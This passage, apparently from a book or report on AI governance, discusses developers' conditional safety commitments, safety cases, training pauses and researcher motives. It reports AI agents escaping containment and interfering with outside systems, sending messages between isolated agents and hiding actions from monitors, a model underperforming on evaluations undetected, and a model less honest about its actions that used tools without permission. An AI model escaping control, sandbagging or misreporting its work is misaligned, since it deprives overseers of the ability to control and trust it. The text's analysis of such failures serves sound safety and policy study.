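Finally, $q$ depends on how much money, computing power and skill other developers have, and on what they expect of each other. A company that could trust its rivals to wait would have much less reason to hurry.

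## What developers have promised to do before building further

Developers have tried to build trust by making conditional commitments, which are promises to stop or add safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies and finds that all three include conditions for halting development if the safeguards are too weak.

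### How a conditional commitment works

The developer names a dangerous capability, chooses a test for it, says which safeguards a model with that capability needs, and promises to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, a company might worry that a model could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. It could promise not to release such a model until filters block requests for that help and the company's security can keep criminals from stealing the parameters. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree to such a promise, because sceptics expect it never to take effect.

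The test has to give enough warning. Developers test at intervals, and a model can improve a lot between tests. Suppose a capability doubles every $d$ months, the developer tests every $\Delta$ months, and the danger begins at level $D$. The developer should act as soon as a test shows a level of

$$T = f \times \frac{D}{2^{\Delta/d}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the model's real ability that the test brings out. Suppose the danger begins with tasks that take a person 40 hours, capability doubles every four months, and developers test it every six months. Then even a perfect test should trigger the safeguards at about 14 hours. If the test brings out only half of the model's ability, it should trigger them at about 7 hours.

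Developers don't know any of these numbers well. Nobody has established the level at which most of the worrying capabilities become dangerous, and some abilities improve in sudden jumps instead of doubling steadily. The share $f$ may be the hardest to estimate, because GPT-6 Astra can underperform on an evaluation when told to, without the monitors noticing. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

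Someone also has to decide whether the condition applies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Google DeepMind sends its response plans to its own councils for approval, and OpenAI has a safety advisory group that reports to its leaders and a committee of its board. These people know the systems better than outsiders do, but they work for or oversee the company that the delay would hurt.

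### What a safety case has to show

A conditional commitment lets a developer continue until a test indicates danger, while a safety case requires the developer to justify going ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

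Suppose a developer wants to train a model that writes and runs code, and claims that the training is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company. That claim might rest on three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model will rarely try to leave its restricted environment | Its behaviour in thousands of earlier tasks | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
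| If it tries, the environment will probably hold | Other AI agents attacked the environment and failed to get out | A more capable model finds a route they missed |
| If it gets out, a monitor will probably stop it in time | The monitor caught most staged escapes | The model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning |

The developer can then put numbers on the claims and combine them:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{escape})$$

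With invented values of 5%, 10% and 10%, the chance of harm is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The last term covers only models that have already escaped, and a model clever enough to escape may also be good at fooling monitors. If the monitor misses half of those cases, the chance of harm rises to 1 in 400, even though the monitor still catches ordinary attempts as well as before.

Setting the argument out like this lets a critic challenge one number at a time. But the number for attempts depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. The developer can count the model's past escape attempts and predict its behaviour from them, but can't explain what would make it try to escape in a new situation.

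### The history of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level.

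Anthropic first applied its stricter third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because its tests couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous knowledge of weapons, though they hadn't established that it did. This was cautious, and fairly easy for Anthropic because the safeguards were ready. A company whose tests left the same doubt, but which had no safeguards ready, would have had to stop, possibly for a danger that didn't exist.

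Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and puts Anthropic's commitments related to competitors in an appendix. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for external review. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has the same main parts.

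In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument against pausing alone was that the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The pledge had never been as binding as many people thought, because Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

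*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, cautiously welcomed the change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. It valued the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

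Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise one doesn't expect to keep, but the condition about competitors leaves a serious gap. If two companies are equally advanced and both follow the same rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause. A close race is also when both are most tempted to be careless. The original pledge, as written, didn't have this problem, though nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it in a close race.

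### OpenAI's pauses

During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past the restrictions meant to contain them several times and interfered with systems outside the company.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the first of these incidents, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. According to Axios, OpenAI gave models meant for release a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

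A second pause began on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company relied on, as well as ways to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

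METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

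Eleven days was long enough to repair software and test the repairs, but not to explain why the models had tried to get out, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have explained it. The pause strengthened the second claim in the example safety case much more than the first.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose training it had not paused. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

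This is good evidence that tests can stop a release. They caught a fault in an otherwise nearly ready model, and the company accepted the delay. The delay was short, though, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 17 November.

Also on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that goal an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

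Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat, and should track how often models recognise tests, with a threshold that blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and a monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

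By November OpenAI had gone further, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company is frank about the gap in understanding, and restricting access is a sensible way to work around it for now.

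### Changing the order of the work

These measures make developers wait until their safeguards are ready. A more general idea is to control the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many countries or groups had the means to attack.

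If a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the protection against it in twelve, delaying both by three years still leaves two years without protection. Bringing the protection forward by three years would close the gap, and so would delaying only the dangerous technology by three years. This is difficult with AI because, as Soares warned, the same research often advances both the technology and the protection.

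In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised a much stricter proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on deep learning, signed it, among others.

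The statement applies the plan-first position to one technology and doesn't restrict most other AI research. But it doesn't specify who would count as a scientist or how large a majority would amount to a consensus. A consensus also wouldn't be enough if it rested on weak evidence. Soares's suggestion that several teams first predict a model's strange errors would give scientists firmer evidence on which to agree.

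The same institute grades developers on six subjects in its AI Safety Index. One is "existential safety", meaning how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including its plans for controlling such systems. Institute staff gather evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies, and independent experts award the grades. No company got higher than a D for existential safety in the December 2025 edition or the one before it.

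The grades are expert judgements of the evidence the companies made available, so a company with a good unpublished plan could get a poor grade. The institute campaigns for a ban, but it leaves the grading to outsiders. Even companies with much better overall grades did badly on this subject, which suggests that the experts were not simply marking down companies they disliked. The December grades predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's work on safety cases.

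In September 2026 the head of a leading developer called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay's title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026 that it links to. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because the recent incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computers.

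His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not want to halt training, and the steps need not come strictly in order.

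Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that spending one or two extra years studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

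### A ceiling and a six-week delay

Two more detailed proposals followed in November. On the 22nd, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to pass a shared ceiling on capability until they could monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that one of his proposed measures is perplexity, another way of expressing a model's loss in predicting the next token. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right next token rose from 37% to 40%. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they would be.

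That admission shows why it would be hard to base a ceiling on the loss. Companies also use different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Later training can make a model more capable without changing the loss from its first stage. Pachocki acknowledges these problems and wants several measures. A single number might still help as a rough limit on scale, as long as nobody treated it as a measure of danger.

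*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is essentially Anthropic's 2023 pledge, but it would apply to every company, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving the pledge up.

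Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

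A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

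None of this amounts to a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a debate inside both companies over whether to keep some future models private or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced a decision to do either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

### Losing ground to competitors

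Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way for developers to share the competitive disadvantage of pausing. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. They analyse the danger together and resume once they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason. It said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies were being as careful.

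Governments have been less willing to support a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. The plan invites that reaction because it proposes talks with China but also tighter limits on the chips China can buy. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes involving the United Nations and borrowing from arms control, where rivals have found ways to check on each other despite their distrust.

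Going slowly may hurt companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although the company was also joining a major index that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see it begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. That is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there could bring legal trouble. It also means that the November news was older than it looked. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

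Embedded evaluators could check such claims, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised because they still want to protect their trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that is winning the race. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this objection, as long as the companies don't write the rules.

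### Whether to slow down at all

Some people see no need to slow down, partly because delay also harms people. Amodei takes this argument seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. It also follows from Kapoor's view that limiting what a model can reach may be enough. OpenAI's experience counts against relying on such limits too heavily, because its agents kept finding gaps in ones its engineers had thought secure. Elon Musk took a middle position. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would protect people from misuse, but not from accidents inside a company.

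Mowshowitz, by contrast, objects that Amodei's proposals are too weak. Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". The promise includes no threshold for stopping and no test for whether it has been met. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how the company would discover that it was wrong.

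## How motives and commitment shape research

Amodei may have good reasons to believe that people can build AI safely, but he also runs a company that depends on it. Researchers in the field have similar stakes in their own conclusions. These motives affect which problems people study, what they publish and when they stop, though a motive doesn't make a claim false.

### The pull of discovery

In April 1954 an American government board held hearings on whether the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, could keep his security clearance. One complaint was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he admitted signing a 1949 statement that such a bomb should never be produced. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better design, and Oppenheimer's opposition had faded. On 13 April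 he explained to the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg, 2002). He said that people argue about what to do with an invention only after they have succeeded in making it.

The 1949 statement had objected that the weapon could kill enormous numbers of civilians. A working design made that objection more serious, so if Oppenheimer described himself accurately, he changed his mind because the solution was elegant, even though it didn't answer his own argument. But he was defending himself before people who doubted his loyalty, and a technical reason for his earlier opposition was safer to give than a moral one. President Truman had also ordered work on the bomb in 1950, so there was less for an adviser to oppose.

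Joseph Rotblat, another physicist, left the atomic bomb project in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up its own. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and wanted to find out before debating how to use the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers.

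In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton gave an answer like Oppenheimer's. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society in which Hinton, then at Google, told Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

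Geoffrey Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070, and it is easier to follow one's curiosity when the danger seems 55 years away. By 2023 he thought the danger was much closer, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about it. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work. According to MIT Sloan, he wished he had a simple solution to promote but didn't.

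### What each motive changes

Curiosity draws researchers to interesting problems, which may not be the most important ones. Google DeepMind's researchers announced a change of direction in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and admitted there that they and their colleagues are biased towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. Dull work suffers as a result. For example, OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, and such a test would have taught nobody anything deep. Curious researchers can also end a project too early, because a puzzle stops being interesting once someone has solved it, even if nobody has checked the answer on another model.

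Employers and journals shape research through career incentives. Young researchers need results that look new, so spending a year on a careful but failed attempt to reproduce someone else's finding does little for their careers. Employers also decide which questions count as part of the field. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries that Resolution, a well-funded organisation hiring widely for alignment research, could narrow what everyone else studies if it becomes the main place for principled work on alignment. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he accepts that it may be reasonable for Resolution to hire people for research directions it has already chosen. He also fears that its plan to automate alignment research will produce a lot of progress in AI capabilities.

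Access to the computing power needed to study large models depends on money, and financial pressure can override the views of a company's leader. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argues that if a worried leader slows down, investors will push the leader to speed up again, or replace the leader, or back a competitor. This is plausible, although Anthropic's shares didn't fall on the day it announced a delay.

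Motives can be hard to separate even when a company states them. In 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Either reason would have been enough, so the omission doesn't show how much OpenAI cared about each.

Researchers who want to prevent harm may decide not to publish at all. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, but a team in Paris published anyway. The next year he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them, but the example shows that secrecy can delay a dangerous technology as well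 as hide mistakes.

We can predict little about what people will do from their wish to prevent harm, because the same wish can also lead them to build dangerous technology. Fear of a German bomb started the American project, and Anthropic's founders hoped that a careful company at the frontier would make AI safer. Even research aimed purely at safety may backfire. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post by Wei Dai, calls a problem "illegible" if the people who decide whether to release a system don't recognise it. Fixing only the problems they do recognise may remove the last obstacle to releasing a system that still has illegible ones.

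### Whether scientists should be detached

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, share their results, be disinterested, and examine every claim sceptically. Scientists can be disinterested in Merton's sense and still have selfish motives, because the institutions of science control how they act on those motives. Other experts check their results, so even an ambitious scientist has good reason to be honest.

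This depends on other experts being able to check the evidence. Outsiders can't check much of it for frontier models, so they have to rely more on the motives of the people inside the companies.

Ian Mitroff tested how well Merton's norms described real scientists. For a study published in 1974, he interviewed 42 eminent scientists who were analysing Moon rocks, returning to them over three and a half years of the Apollo missions. Most thought the ideal of the detached scientist was naive. The three scientists they most often named as extremely attached to their own theories were also among those they considered the most outstanding. Mitroff concluded that science also has counter-norms, such as secrecy and strong commitment, and that it needs both kinds of norm.

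His sample limits what one can conclude from this. He chose successful scientists, so it was unlikely to include people whose stubbornness had ruined their careers. The same colleagues judged both attachment and quality, and may have noticed famous people's attachments more. The outstanding scientists also weren't necessarily right. The main theories of the Moon's origin that scientists brought to Apollo all lost ground to one that became popular in the 1980s, in which a body about the size of Mars struck the young Earth.

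Thomas Kuhn and Michael Polanyi explained why attachment to a theory might still help research. Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in a 1961 lecture on the function of dogma that scientists who take a theory for granted will spend years on detailed problems that nobody else would bother with. They also know precisely what to expect, so they notice when an experiment goes wrong, which someone with no firm expectations might miss.

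Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that scientists rely on passion to judge which facts are worth pursuing and to keep going before they have proof. He had experience of this from the First World War, when he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, and Albert Einstein and other leading scientists rejected it. New work on the forces between molecules supported the theory in 1930, but chemists took decades to accept it. Polanyi still defended the people who had dismissed him, because he thought a science that took every unorthodox idea seriously would have no time for anything else.

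Both arguments assume that other people hold different views and are free to test them. One stubborn researcher may then help the field, even if wrong. Stubbornness helps less when a whole field is excited about the same method, or when one person's belief determines what a company releases.

### When commitment becomes motivated reasoning

A strong belief and a biased response to evidence can look the same from outside. Bayes' rule separates them:

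$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{idea true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{idea false})}$$

Suppose several independent experiments go against an idea, and each result is three times as likely if the idea is false as if it is true. A researcher should divide the odds that the idea is true by 3 after each result, but one engaged in motivated reasoning finds an excuse each time and divides by only, say, 1.2.

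| Researcher | Confidence at the start | After 3 bad results | After 6 bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate belief, fair to the evidence | 80% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Strong belief, fair to the evidence | 99% | 79% | 12% |
| Moderate belief, excuses the evidence | 80% | 70% | 57% |

After three bad results, the strong believer is more confident in the idea than the one who makes excuses. After six, the strong believer has nearly given up, while the other still thinks the idea is probably right. Commitment is useful when it keeps someone working through early failures, provided that they still give later failures full weight as evidence against the idea.

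A researcher who strongly believes a hypothesis needs to run enough experiments before changing course. This is usually fine in a laboratory, but it is much more dangerous when a developer strongly believes that its next model will be safe, because one of the bad results needed to change its mind might be a disaster.

### The dispute over curiosity and impact

DeepMind's interpretability team advised researchers to tie their work to problems that matter for safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team aims for curiosity-driven work to show some sign of success within about two weeks. He thinks curiosity can be very powerful, but that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research."

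In the comments on the announcement, Ngo replied that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He wants more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he prefers approaches whose success researchers could recognise in advance.

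He is probably right that nobody could have planned the greatest discoveries around their effects. But people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Suppose an ordinary project reliably produces 1 unit of value, while an open-ended one has a 1-in-500 chance of producing 1,000. The open-ended project is worth twice as much on average. If 100 researchers choose it, though, the chance that any of them succeeds is

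$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 18\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how open-ended research could be more valuable on average and still give a small field no results before powerful AI arrives.

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, offers some evidence on whether freedom helps. It compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on shorter government grants tied to specific projects. The Hughes scientists wrote considerably more of the most highly cited papers, and also more flops. This supports Ngo, although the institute may have been good at picking people who would have done well anyway.

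The DeepMind team's favourite example is Jack Lindsey's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end, but not much help along the way. The team thinks he can work with looser rules because his group has good research taste and is among the first to examine each new Claude model.

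*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses a story about Galileo to make its case. In 1609 Galileo improved the new telescope from about three-fold to twenty-fold magnification and showed the Venetian Senate ships still far out at sea. The senators saw the military value and doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for which Bau saw no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long worked on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text, adding that he wasn't recommending "idle random musings".

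The corrected story supports both sides. Galileo looked at the sky out of curiosity, but he had a question in mind and an instrument that practical people had paid him to improve. Darwin would have missed Nanda's deadline by more than twenty years, but Galileo would have met it. He first saw the moons on 7 January 1610 and had worked out by about the middle of the month that they circled Jupiter.

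Wei Dai raised a different objection to Ngo. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces Dai as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency. Dai agreed that curiosity drives discovery, but he thought it had also driven most of the progress in AI until commercial motives took over in the last few years, and so had helped create the danger. He therefore hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. He said his own early interest in cryptocurrency might have done more harm than good.

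Ngo answered that the first AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers put this aside in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the past. Hinton fits it poorly, since he spent decades on neural networks largely because he wanted to know how the brain works, and this still led to more capable machines. Dai's argument is therefore a good reason for researchers to consider how others might use a discovery before they publish it. It is a weaker reason to stop studying existing models, especially now that companies will pay for progress in capability whether or not curiosity motivates researchers.

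Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from incremental work. He called this work engineering, though it includes much of what universities call science, and he thought it could reduce the risk substantially. His argument assumes that the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so a small improvement raises that chance most when it is near 50%. For example, an improvement that raises a 50% chance to 62% would raise a 1% chance to only 1.6%. Shah therefore found it strange to expect little from incremental work without also thinking that disaster was nearly certain.

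Ngo put the probability of disaster below 50%, but said that engineering relies too much on luck and can easily do harm. Shah replied that any group of safety researchers, including one doing basic science, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse.

Many small changes by craftsmen made steam boilers safer, which supports Shah's view. But he gave no count to support his claim about progress in general, and he has a stake in the dispute because he works at the same company as Nanda. It is also unclear how to classify a discovery like Darwin's, which drew on thousands of small observations by other people.

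Shah's advice is probably better for one researcher choosing a project this year, because current models offer plenty of problems on which a few months' work could help. But it would be a mistake for the whole field to follow it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes a similar point, that even people who would rather improve AI models than stop to analyse them should hope somebody else is trying to analyse them.

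### What AI researchers say and do

Surveys show more about researchers' opinions than about their motives. For a 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, but 70% opposed halting AGI research until there were ways to make AGI fully safe and controllable. For another 2025 report, University College London researchers surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found them much more positive about AI than the British public.

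In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. The least concerned experts knew the fewest such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

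None of these surveys can show whether someone works on AI out of curiosity, for the salary or to make it safer. Asking people directly would be unreliable too, because they like to give reasons that make them look good and may not know their real ones. Respondents can also agree that researchers should be concerned without doing anything about it themselves.

Resignations require more sacrifice, so they reveal more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, left the same year and said that safety had come second to "shiny products". Ngo resigned from OpenAI's governance team, according to the podcast Manifold. In February 2026 Mrinank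 Sharma, lead author of the 2023 study of flattery in language models, left Anthropic with a public letter warning that the world was in peril.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. A few departures from companies with thousands of employees also don't show what the rest think. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears might stay to make the next model safer, and from outside would look just like someone who stayed for the money. If the most worried people leave, their former employer may also become less careful.

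Refusals by employees have occasionally changed what a company did. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the project continued, with Palantir, another technology company, taking on work for it, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

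### Practices that limit self-deception

Researchers can't easily change their motives, but they can make it harder for those motives to affect the result. One way is to write down the prediction, and what would count against it, before running the experiment. Otherwise a researcher can try many analyses and report the one that worked. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

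Medicine offers some evidence that it helps to make researchers register their main measure of success in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only 2 did. Other things had also changed, including the treatments doctors used for comparison, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

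A task with a checkable answer serves a similar purpose when researchers don't know in advance what they will find. One project that the DeepMind team supervised compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. Their next-token predictions were mostly similar but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. The researchers guessed that the base model could already correct itself but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which it probably wouldn't have done if the guess had been wrong.

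The DeepMind team adds that a check shouldn't rely on the researchers' own concepts. If researchers claim to have found a feature for evaluation awareness, it is better to show that changing the feature alters what the model does than to support the claim only with another interpretability tool, which might share the first tool's faults. A check can also go wrong if researchers care too much about passing it. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies without saying so.

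Lindsey's team had to avoid the subtler risk of tuning their steering vector to produce the result they were testing for. They could reasonably adjust the vector until the model stopped mentioning that it was in a test. But if they had kept adjusting it until the model misbehaved, they would have found misbehaviour whether or not the model was normally inclined to it.

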